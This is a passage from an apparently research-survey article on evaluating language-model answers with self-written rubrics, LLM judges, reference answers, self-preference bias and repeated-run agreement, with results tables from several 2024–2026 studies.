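A judge could use the same checklist for every problem, asking whether each answer is accurate, clear and complete. Qin and colleagues compared this approach with problem-specific criteria on 87 agent tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote between 4 and 15 criteria for each task without seeing any run, and GPT-5.4 mini checked the logs against them. The AUROC below measures how well each method ranked runs that passed the official tests above runs that failed. The last column shows how often each method preferred the same run as human annotators, who compared runs from 12 of the tasks.

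| Method | AUROC | Same preference as people |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.619 | 61% |
| Five generic questions for every task | 0.613 | 57% |
| TICK | 0.598 | 69% |
| Qin and colleagues' task-specific criteria | 0.689 | 73% |

Splitting one question into five generic ones did not help, so any advantage from using criteria must come from their content. The AUROC column overstates the last method's performance because its criteria came partly from the official tests, which also decided which runs had passed. Even with this advantage, the 95% confidence interval for its lead over a single overall score ran from −0.002 to 0.118, which just includes zero. The comparison with people is fairer, and there both kinds of task-specific criteria did better than the generic questions and the overall score.

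In *RubricRAG*, Dhole (2026) gave judges criteria from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, at different levels of detail, from five general headings such as accuracy and completeness to physicians' criteria for the particular question. The judges picked the better of two answers most reliably with the question-specific criteria. With broader criteria, both answers often passed, which produced ties. The bad answers were probably easy to spot, because a model had written them to satisfy criteria for unrelated questions.

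Criteria written for each case don't always work better than shared ones. Zhou and Tan graded 100 replies that authors had written to peer reviewers, and tested whether the scores predicted which reviewers would change their ratings. The AUROC was 0.587 for checklists written for each review and 0.668 for one shared checklist built from three predefined dimensions. A shared checklist may be enough when all the outputs are of the same kind and people already know what makes a good one.

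### Borrowing criteria from similar questions

A model that writes its own rubric can miss relevant criteria. Dhole's method, RubricRAG, addresses this by searching a library of questions with expert-written rubrics for those most similar to the new question. The model receives these questions and their rubrics as examples, 20 in the HealthBench experiments, before it writes a new rubric. A judge then checks each criterion in a separate call. Criteria add or subtract points, and the total is divided by the points available for good behavior.

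Dhole tested this with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, by grading the same answers with the model's rubrics and with physicians' rubrics. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.43 when the model wrote rubrics without examples, 0.47 with random examples and 0.55 with retrieved ones. Retraining the model on physicians' rubrics gave only 0.46.

In one question, a woman in labor at a rural health post with no surgery unit asked what to do if there were complications. Without examples, the model wrote ten sensible but general criteria, such as recommending immediate transfer to a better-equipped facility. It mistakenly gave negative points to five of them that described good behavior, such as not downplaying the urgency. The positive and negative points each add up to 17, so an answer that met all ten criteria would score zero. Errors like this may explain why rubrics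 written without examples gave an average score slightly below zero, while the physicians' rubrics gave 0.37.

With retrieved examples, the criteria for the same question became more practical and covered monitoring, hydration and preparing for transport. Only one good behavior still carried negative points. But the list became repetitive. It gave points for urging a transfer and separately deducted points for not urging one, so the same advice counted twice.

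RubricRAG only loosely fits the idea of self-generated criteria, because it depends on rubrics that experts have already written for similar questions, even though nobody writes one for the new question. In fields without such rubrics, the model must rely on its own knowledge.

### Writing criteria after reading the answer

Some faults are hard to foresee from the task alone, such as a contradiction in the fourth step of a particular math solution. *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) therefore shows a model the answer before asking it to write the criteria. Each criterion describes what every score from 0 to 5 would mean for that answer. A second model then takes one criterion at a time and produces a score, a reason, a suggested change and a rewritten answer.

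The criteria adapted to the answers. Du and colleagues compared pairs of criteria lists and measured what share of the words in the criteria's titles appeared in only one list. The share was 37% when the lists were written for different answers to the same question, and 9% when both were written from the question alone.

Human raters also preferred these criteria to a fixed list of nine generic ones. On 240 question-answer pairs, relevance rose from 3.33 to 3.97 out of 5, and coverage of the likely faults rose from 4.03 to 4.24. But the raters did not compare these criteria with ones written from the question alone, so the improvement may have come from tailoring the criteria to the question rather than from seeing the answer.

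CriticGen's scores have a correlation of 0.956 with reference scores. GPT-5 produced the reference scores, and Du and colleagues kept only those that two other models matched. CriticGen learned from scores produced the same way, so the correlation mainly shows how well it imitates strong models. On an outside benchmark, its training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's correlation only from 0.752 to 0.756.

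The rewritten answers provide more useful evidence that specific feedback helps. GPT-5 judged 73% of them better than the originals and 7% worse. When CriticGen was trained without the written reasons, the share of better answers fell from 74% to 60%.

If the criteria are written after reading the answer, different answers to the same question get different lists, so their scores are not directly comparable. The list may also follow the answer's framing and miss what the answer left out. A compromise is to write criteria by contrasting sample answers of varying quality, without looking at the one to be graded. In Zhou and Tan's test, a method of this kind ranked the preferred answer higher in 70 of 100 pairs, compared with 75 for TICK. That difference is too small to show which method is better.

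### How detailed the criteria and scores should be

A criterion can include the expected answer. A model in Furuhashi and colleagues' study that was asked to differentiate 2x² + 5x could write a criterion about applying the power rule, or one requiring the answer 4x + 5. The second is much easier to check, but it is useful only if the model solved the problem correctly when it wrote the list. Otherwise, the judge would reject correct answers.

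Yes-or-no verdicts suit requirements like a date or a word limit. Tone and clarity come in degrees, so a graded scale can record an improvement that a yes-or-no verdict would miss. But finer scales do not necessarily help. When Saha and colleagues replaced their scale of 1 to 5 with one of 1 to 10, agreement with people's verdicts fell from 52% to 50% on 100 writing examples, and the order of the answers affected the verdicts slightly more.

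They also found that raising the maximum number of criteria from two to five hardly changed agreement with people, but reduced the share of verdicts that depended on order from 22% to 12%. Using a separate call for each criterion multiplies the cost, and their comparison with grading all criteria at once is the best evidence here that it can be worthwhile. They used a 2023 model, though, and newer models may be better at keeping several criteria apart in one call.

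### Criteria that change as people read

The procedure assumes that someone can say what a good answer needs before seeing one, but Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that people often cannot. They gave a tool called EvalGen to nine professionals who build software with language models. GPT-4 suggested criteria, the participants edited them, and the tool turned them into automatic checks. Most participants worked on a task in which GPT-3.5 Turbo picked out well-known people and organizations from tweets.

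Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to change those criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Five of the nine did both. In one case of reinterpretation, two participants had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the outputs failed, they wanted to require this only of most names.

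More time might not have settled the matter, because there may be no fixed set of correct verdicts for an evaluation tool to discover. Shankar and colleagues raise this doubt, pointing out that teachers revise their grading rubrics as they meet new mistakes and courts refine legal standards as new cases arrive.

This is a serious objection to treating a list written in advance as complete, but a weaker one to using such a list at all. Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by how well GPT-4's suggestions reflected what they wanted, and one called them a cure for writer's block. The study was also small, and each person had at most 40 minutes to use the tool.

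Not every revision is an improvement. The two participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realized what they wanted, or they may have lowered their standards to suit the model. Fixing a criterion in advance protects against lowering standards in this way. One of the two also marked some outputs as failures only to stay consistent with earlier grades, so people who revise their criteria need to regrade earlier outputs.

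When there are many outputs to assess, people can combine the two approaches. They can read a sample, revise the model's list of criteria, regrade the sample, and then use the final list unchanged for everything else. One participant thought everyone should look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. The list would need another review whenever the model or its instructions changed, because the new outputs can contain new kinds of mistakes.

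Human selection of criteria can also improve the checks, though not always. Shankar and colleagues chose the criteria for EvalGen and compared it with a fully automatic system on two tasks. For product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs, while the automatic system's nine caught 49%. Both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good outputs. On the other task, which used medical records, the two systems performed equally well.

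None of this is possible when a system has to judge a single answer immediately, before anyone has read it. The criteria are then the model's first guess at what matters, and people can correct them only for later requests, after seeing what the model missed.

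## The case that outside evidence is still needed

The skeptics' case starts from a single false belief that shapes both a model's answers and the criteria it writes.

### Two situations that look the same

Suppose a pharmacist asks a model for the maximum daily dose of a drug, and the model answers 4 grams in all ten runs. The model also writes the criterion "states that the maximum is 4 grams" and, acting as judge, passes the answer. Agreement and the rubric score are both 1.0 whether 4 grams is still the correct limit or the regulator lowered it to 3 grams after the model's training ended, because the model and the prompt are the same in both cases.

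Any rule that uses only these records must accept the answer with the same probability, $\alpha$, in both situations. It therefore has a $1-\alpha$ chance of rejecting the answer when the answer is right, and an $\alpha$ chance of accepting it when it is wrong. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. More runs or a longer rubric would not help, because their results would also be the same in both situations.

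Jason Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, proves a version of this for calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, each with 90% confidence. If 900 are right, the calibration error is 0, and if none are right, it is 0.9. The answers and confidences could be identical in both cases, so an estimate made without checking any answers must be off by at least 0.45 in one of them.

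In a related proof, *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) shows that a detector of false output cannot, in most cases, learn from true statements alone, even with unlimited data and computing power. For example, the true statements might be either all the whole numbers or only those up to some unknown limit, while a model outputs every whole number. However many true examples the detector has seen, the limit could lie just above the largest, so it cannot tell whether any of the model's output is false. A single number labelled false would show that some of it is. The paper also proves that when the detector receives both true and false examples, labelled as such, detection eventually succeeds in every case its framework covers.

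### Worst cases and averages

These proofs rule out a guarantee that holds whatever the facts are, but they don't establish how often a model gives the same wrong answer on every run. If a model is right on 95% of the questions where all its runs agree, full agreement is good evidence that an answer is correct, although someone has to check some answers to learn that figure.

Jason Wang's claim that self-evaluation provides "zero information" refers to calibration error in the worst case. In the same study, three models were more accurate when they were more confident, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.95 on a large set of exam questions. *The Verification Tax* also applies the result to any judge, however capable, but this holds only if the facts could change without changing the judge's verdicts. A judge trained after the regulator's decision might well reject the answer of 4 grams,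 so a different model can sometimes supply outside evidence.

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions. It changed each question in ways such as rewording it or reordering the options, and measured how consistent the answers were. Keeping only the consistent answers retained 90% of the cases and lowered the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. The filter helped, but about one in 17 of the answers it kept was still wrong.

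### Grading with and without an answer key

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a judge depends on a correct answer. The test used 160 business and finance questions, which financial professionals wrote with answers, and 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators marked each of the 1,200 responses. The researchers dropped the 14% on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

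Five of the models then served as judges, each returning the majority vote of five runs. They judged answers without a reference answer, with one they had written themselves, or with one written by a human. The results below are for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and show its agreement with the annotators as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task, and whether GPT-4o had answered the question correctly | No reference | Its own reference | Human reference |
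|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the correct response of two, answered correctly | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Choose the correct response of two, answered wrongly | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Grade one response, answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Grade one response, answered wrongly | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

Without a human reference, GPT-4o was a poor judge of questions it could not answer, and voting over five runs did not make up for this. Any extra difficulty in grading those questions explains little of this, because a human reference raised kappa above 0.8. Having GPT-4o write its own reference first did not help on these questions and seems to have made it worse at choosing between two responses. The same risk exists when a model puts an expected answer into its criteria.

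The reference has to be correct, but it does not have to come from a person. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' average kappa was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with expert-verified GPT-4o answers. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had edited to be wrong. References need to be verified, because even those supplied with a benchmark can be flawed. Krumdick and colleagues found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15 of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers supplied with the MT-Bench questions.

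This problem persists in newer judges, though it should arise less often because they can answer more questions. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to accept wrong answers when they had no reference answer. In some settings, adding a reference answer reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts, and human annotations generally supported the changes.

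### Judges that grade their own output

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether precise criteria leave a judge little room for error. They used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements such as "no commas". A program can check each requirement, so the correct verdict is known. Twelve models wrote responses and judged one another's.

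The researchers measured how often each judge passed criteria that a response had failed. They divided the judge's rate on its own responses by its average rate on responses from unrelated models. A judge that wrongly passes 30% of the failed criteria in its own responses and 20% of those in unrelated models' responses has a ratio of 1.5, which means it is 50% more likely to wrongly pass a failed criterion when the response is its own.

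On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.47, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.48 to 2.53. The paper's main finding is that judges can be more than 50% more likely to mark a failed criterion as passed when the response is their own or comes from a model in the same family. This finding rests mainly on a second test, LiveCodeBench, in which judges predicted whether a program would pass particular tests. Six judges had ratios above 1.5 there, and GPT-5's ratio was 20. GPT-5 got 97% of its verdicts on LiveCodeBench right and rarely marked a failed test as passed in other models' code, so even a modest rate of this error on its own code produces a large ratio.

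Part of this could be because a model that misreads a programming problem when it writes the code may misread it again when it judges the code. Recognition also seems to matter. Pombal and colleagues asked nine of the judges to guess which responses were their own. On the coding test, the ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own responses that they recognized and 0.72 for those they did not.

Using several judges helped only partly. On the coding test, a majority vote of five judges from different model families cut the ratio for GPT-5's responses from 20 to about 4. On IFEval, the vote made no statistically significant difference. The five judges also tended to pass the same criteria that responses had failed, and a vote among them cannot correct errors they share.

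HealthBench, the medical benchmark with physicians' criteria, is closer to ordinary use because many of its criteria call for judgment. No program can verify those, so the researchers used the majority vote of five large judge models as the reference. Relative to that reference, and after allowing for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 scored its own responses too high by more than 4 points out of 100. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored its own too high by almost 11 points, while the two Llama models showed no strong self-preference. These figures are less certain than those from IFEval because the reference came from models.

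People wrote the requirements in all three tests, so the bias came only from the grading. A model that also writes the criteria could favor its own response at that stage too, but the experiment did not test this.

### What outside evidence costs

Outside evidence comes in several forms, which differ in price and in what they can settle:

| Evidence | Main cost | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Expert time for every question | Questions with one correct answer |
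| Expert criteria | Expert time for every problem or type of problem | Open-ended work, if the judge applies them correctly |
| Executable tests | Writing the tests, since running them is cheap | Code, formats and anything else a program can check |
| Small labelled sample | Expert verdicts on some of the outputs | Error rates for a type of request, but not single answers |
| A different model | An extra model call | Almost any task, but only for errors the models do not share |

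Each question and answer in the finance set took about an hour to write, clean and verify. Having an expert verify a model's draft answer may take less time, and the results for GPT-4o's verified answers suggest that it works almost as well.

References can also be incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined one set of 624 answers and found that grading against references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the reference left out a valid answer. A match with the reference is therefore strong evidence that an answer is right, but answers that don't match need a second check.

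Expert judgment is not perfect ground truth either. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam essay that three human examiners scored 1, 7 and 8 points. The strictest examiner gave minimal credit because the essay omitted the decisive legal provision, while another considered the provision implicit. Three language models gave the same essay between 5.5 and 6. The case shows that experts also need explicit criteria, though the models' closer agreement does not make them right.

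A program is outside evidence only if its requirements come from outside the model. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026), programs graded how relevant text passages were to a search topic. Programs written without labelled examples gave the lowest grade to more than a quarter of the passages that human assessors had given the highest grade. That share fell below 9% for programs written with some of the assessors' grades as examples.

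A labelled sample can also correct a judge's average. Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 outputs. Experts grade another 100 and pass 70 of them, while the judge passes 82. The judge is too generous by 12 percentage points, so the corrected pass rate is 68%. In symbols, if $\tilde{s}$ is the judge's verdict and $s$ the expert's, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j-\tilde{s}_j\right)$$

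where the judge alone grades the $N$ outputs and both grade the other $n$.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out how many expert verdicts such a correction can save. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts', the judge can make each expert verdict worth at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$ verdicts. They proved that if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the answers it grades, $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most halve the number of expert verdicts needed. In their experiments, larger savings were rare and appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

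As a model gets better, someone also has to check more of its answers to learn how often it still fails, because rare errors take more labels to find. If 1% of outputs are wrong, a random sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of containing no errors.

### The reply from defenders of the two methods

Defenders answer that checking is often easier than producing. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 equals 8,051. Dorner and colleagues exempt tasks that are much easier to judge than to perform from their limit. Counting the words in an email and looking for a phone number are of this kind. The finance questions were not, because a judge often had to solve the problem to know whether a response was right.

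Some errors can also be found without an answer key. Random mistakes make runs disagree, and a model that accepts both a claim and its opposite must be wrong about one of them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses such contradictions to prove that pairs of models share errors. On three datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone were enough to prove that at least 2% to 11% of them were false. Detecting the rest required outside evidence. Checking the 4-gram dose would require it too if the model denied every other limit, since its answers would then be consistent.

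In some tasks, labels may add little. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) compared label-free signals of doubt with a labelled dataset for deciding when a model should abstain. It found no clear difference across six models answering short questions in English. However, the test was modest in scale and does not establish that the two are equally good, and a single model graded the answers for correctness.

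Experts cannot grade every answer, which is the most practical objection to requiring outside evidence. At an hour per reference answer, 10,000 requests would take one person about five years of full-time work, and an expert could not grade a reply while a customer waits for it. Skeptics can accept this and still ask for a labelled sample before anyone trusts a signal in a new field, as *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* recommends. That sample must include some answers with full agreement and perfect rubric scores. If experts check only the disputed answers, they will mostly find errors that the signals had already flagged and miss the errors that the model repeats in every run.

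## Does agreement track correctness on hard questions?

The experiments below measured agreement on questions that have an answer key. Several used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Each has four options, and the question writers deliberately made the wrong ones plausible.

### Fifty runs of every question

Kaihua Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (July 2026) uses data from an assignment in a graduate computer science course. Fifty-three people each ran two setups on the same questions, 50 times per question, for a total of 265,000 runs. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. Half of the data came from GPQA Diamond and half from AIME, an American math competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

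Ding then compared the agreement on each question with whether the majority vote was right. The rank correlation between the two was positive in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and question set, but it ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect ordering. These are the results for four of the setups:

| Model | GPQA: mean agreement | GPQA: vote right | GPQA: correlation | AIME: mean agreement | AIME: vote right | AIME: correlation |
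|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.21 | 0.39 | 23% | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 0.35 | 0.46 | 24% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with written reasoning | 0.79 | 58% | 0.38 | 0.61 | 44% | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.20 | 0.46 | 17% | 0.31 |

Agreement was more informative on AIME than on GPQA in every row. One likely reason is that wrong answers can be spread across about a thousand numbers on AIME, but only three options on GPQA.

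GPT-4.1 had the highest agreement on GPQA, but its agreement was the least informative about whether its answers were correct. Its agreement across 50 runs was at least 0.8 on 77% of questions, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. Overall, 52% of its answers were wrong, so keeping only the high-agreement answers would have discarded 23% of answers and lowered the error rate by 4 percentage points. Ding suggests that training after the initial text prediction stage can concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but did not test this.

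Stopping as soon as the runs reach a consensus could save money. In a simulation on the stored runs, this used about 20 runs per question instead of 50, with the same error rate.

The students wrote their own prompts, may have shared code and did not record the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 GPQA questions with recorded versions from April 2025. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than mini's did (0.89 against 0.82), while both models were right 48% of the time. The models are now old, and none is a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering). A few GPQA questions also seem to have a wrong or disputed answer key, so some "confident errors" may be correct answers.

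### Agreeing on a letter

On a multiple-choice test, runs can agree because the model favors a particular letter. Ding checked this with 48 GPQA questions, 12 for each letter that could be correct. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini answered each question 50 times with the answer options in each of three orders: the original and two shuffled ones. If a model chooses an answer for its content, it should still choose that answer when its letter changes.

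Both models often changed their answers when the options were shuffled. The majority answer had the same content in all three orders on 56% of the questions for GPT-4.1 and only 35% for mini. Shuffling lowered mini's accuracy from 50% to 29% and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%, though 48 questions are too few to measure these drops precisely. Both models also chose D only about 15% of the time, regardless of which answer was listed there.

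A simple remedy for this part of the problem is to shuffle the options before every run and count answers by their content instead of their letter. If the model prefers one letter, its votes then spread over different answers, which correctly lowers agreement.

### Voting that hurts most questions and raises the average

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) compared the accuracy of a single run with the accuracy of a vote among 64 runs on each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. Two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, each answered every question at least 64 times.

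| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, single run | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, vote of 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Both results can hold because the losses were mostly small and a few gains were very large. Since a large vote returns the model's most probable answer, it removes a few lucky successes on some questions and many mistakes on others. Ten invented questions show the effect:

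| Number of questions | Right in single runs | Right after a very large vote |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all ten | 38% | 40% |

Voting lowers accuracy on six of the ten questions here but still raises the average. Someone who has one question and can't tell whether voting will help is therefore better off voting, on average. This makes the figures of 56.6% and 65.7% weaker evidence against voting than they seem. They matter because they show how much a person could gain by knowing when to stop at one run. When Bahuguna used the answer key to pick the best number of runs for each question, accuracy rose to 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. Those figures are somewhat inflated, because the same runs were used to choose the number and to score it. A more realistic gain over single runs is 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama.

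### Why two filters added nothing

Without the answer key, deciding when to vote requires another signal, and Bahuguna first tried agreement between runs. The filter took eight runs and returned their most common answer if at least 75% of them gave it. Otherwise, it went on to a vote of 64 runs. Its accuracy was within 0.15 percentage points of always voting with 64 runs. None of the 22 settings Bahuguna tried did meaningfully better.

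Part of the reason is probably mechanical. An answer that wins six of eight runs will almost always win a vote of 64 as well, so the filter returns nearly the same answers as the full vote and saves some runs. To avoid the losses, it would have to recognize the questions whose majority is wrong, and agreement did that poorly:

| Agreement among all runs | Qwen's majority answer right | Llama's majority answer right |
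|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 0.75 or more | 52.5% | 28.6% |

High agreement was a sign of correctness for Qwen but not for Llama. Llama's single runs were right 27.3% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so there was little correctness for agreement to track. Bahuguna regards the failure of agreement as unexplained.

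The other filter used entropy, here a measure of how widely the model spreads probability across possible next tokens. It took four runs and returned their most common answer if the average entropy of their text was low. This too changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points compared with a full vote, but here Bahuguna could identify the reason. Only one of the roughly 600 tokens in a response was the answer, so the filter was measuring how predictable the prose was. In a sample of responses, the average entropy was 0.2232 nats over the whole text and 0.2237 nats with the answer left out.

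### Ranking questions and ranking answers

Qwen's final answers had high confidence even in runs that disagreed with the majority. Bahuguna ran the model again and recorded how far the log-probability of the chosen letter exceeded that of the next-best letter. In those runs, the median gap was at least 20.4 nats, which corresponds to odds of hundreds of millions to one. The text before the answer seems to determine which letter the model writes, whether the reasoning is good or bad.

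Across the whole test, this gap was above 10 nats more often in correct runs (82.0%) than in wrong ones (76.2%). But when Bahuguna compared correct and wrong runs of the same question, the difference disappeared (−1.4 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −5.0 to 2.2).

A signal can separate correct runs from incorrect ones across questions but fail to do so within a single question. Suppose two questions have ten runs each. On the easy question, every run has a gap of 20 nats and nine are right. On the hard question, every run has a gap of 10 nats and two are right. Over all 20 runs, the AUROC is 0.85, since most of the correct runs come from the easy question. But all ten runs of the hard question have the same gap, so it can't identify the two correct ones. Such a signal is useful for deciding which questions to send to an expert, but not for choosing between conflicting answers to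 the same question, which a better vote requires.

Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, did find a signal that works within a question. Their method has three steps:

1. Take a finished run and cut off the last quarter of its reasoning.
2. Let the model write a new ending from that point.
3. Give the answer more weight if the new ending leads to it again.

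In tests of five open reasoning models on math and science problems, correct answers came back more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and problem set. For GPT-OSS-120B on a set of science olympiad problems, the rates were 66.0% for correct answers and 22.3% for wrong ones. The AUROC within questions ranged from 0.54 to 0.80 and was higher than that of every rival signal in 15 of the 20 combinations.

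The gap between those rates lets the right answer win even from a minority. Suppose a question has only two possible answers and a run is right with probability $\pi$. Correct answers come back with probability $r_C$ and wrong ones with probability $r_W$. If the new ending changes the answer, the run gives each answer the same small weight and has no effect on the result. Only the runs that repeat themselves count, so with enough runs the right answer wins when $\pi r_C > (1-\pi) r_W$, or

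$$\pi > \frac{r_W}{r_C + r_W}$$

With rates of 0.660 for correct answers and 0.223 for wrong ones, the right answer needs about 25% of the runs, whereas an ordinary vote needs more than half. The advantage shrinks when wrong answers are also stable. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B repeated 61.7% of its wrong answers and 95.5% of its correct ones, which raises the threshold to 39%. These are averages over many questions, so on some questions the method will do no better than an ordinary vote.

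In practice, Iwase and colleagues' weighted vote mostly improved efficiency, typically matching the accuracy of a very large plain vote with between a fifth and a fourth of the tokens. It requires access to the model's full reasoning, which many commercial services hide. Plain voting helped their models far more than it helped Bahuguna's, raising GPT-OSS-120B from 33.8% to 50.0% on the olympiad problems. The difficulty of a test therefore doesn't determine whether voting is worthwhile.

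### Errors that every run repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied consistent errors on trivia and school science questions. They counted an error as consistent if the greedy answer and 15 sampled answers were all wrong and meant the same thing.

Semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers to a question vary in meaning, detected errors well only when the wrong answers varied. Across four models and two sets of questions, its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for those errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54 for consistent ones. This follows almost directly from the definition, because a consistent error has the lowest possible entropy. A correct answer can at best match it, and looks less certain if its meaning varies between runs.

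Their comparison of model sizes is more informative. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer varying errors, while consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. If that trend continues, repeated runs will catch a smaller share of errors as models grow.

Results from newer models fit this picture. These are the full counts from the finance experiment with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (October 2026), by Xiang Zhang and colleagues, who measured consistency over altered versions of each question:

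| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of 0.8 or more | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Lower consistency | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

An inconsistent answer was nearly six times as likely to be wrong as a consistent one. Even so, 60% of errors were highly consistent, because about 90% of all answers were. In 78% of those consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question. Requiring perfect consistency lowered the consistent errors only from 5.2% to 5.05% of all answers.

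Wrong answers can also be consistent when questions are open-ended. On FinQA, which asks the model to calculate a number from financial tables, 83% of errors were consistent, compared with 48% to 60% on the three multiple-choice sets. A model that reads the wrong row of a table, for example, could reach the same wrong number every time. A mistake in the answer key would look the same, because a model that always gave the right answer would be marked wrong every time.

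### Errors that different models share

Tan and colleagues were optimistic that a second model could expose consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made consistent errors.

Ding found more overlap in a small check with three Claude models, which answered GPQA questions ten times each. The comparison with GPT-4.1 covered 46 questions:

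| Model | Both models wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 questions | 67% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 questions | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 questions | 50% | 27% |

The excess for Opus was not statistically significant. The 9.6% figure is a share of all the smaller model's consistent errors, including those on questions the larger model got right, while this table covers only questions both models got wrong. The two therefore conflict less than they seem to.

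A person who sees two models agree needs to know how often the shared answer is wrong. GPT-4.1 gave the same majority answer as each Claude model on 22 to 29 of the 46 questions (48% to 63%), and 6 to 10 of those shared answers were wrong. So somewhere between a fifth and a half of the shared answers were wrong. That is a lower error rate than GPT-4.1 had alone, but agreement is still far from proof that an answer is correct.

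Zhang and colleagues counted 159 cases in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong, about 3.5 times as many as expected if the models erred independently. Some of that excess is weak evidence of shared misconceptions, because a hard question is hard for both models. Ding's test is better for detecting them because it checks whether two models that are both wrong chose the same wrong answer.

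A second model can provide more than a vote if some labelled answers are available. Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect errors from the answering model's internal activity. Its AUROC on consistent errors was 0.75 to 0.86. The range rose to 0.81 to 0.93 when they added a classifier that used a second model's internal activity as it processed the same answer. But the training labels are outside evidence, so the result supports skeptics of label-free methods as much as it supports defenders.

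### Easy questions and the newest models

Models from late 2026 still vary on questions that people find trivial. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs without rising steam in a picture. The prompts form 136 families of four. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each family has one original question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout.

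The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on one try. When Kelly and colleagues required success on all four attempts in a family, the average for those models fell to 85.8%. The best of them, which Faisal identifies as GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all 18 models.

These errors look closer to random than to repeated failures on the same families. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, it will succeed four times in a row with probability $0.97^4$, or about 89%. If it instead always failed on the same 3% of families, it would succeed four times in a row on the other 97%. The observed average is close to 89%. Each of the five best models also succeeded at least once in every family.

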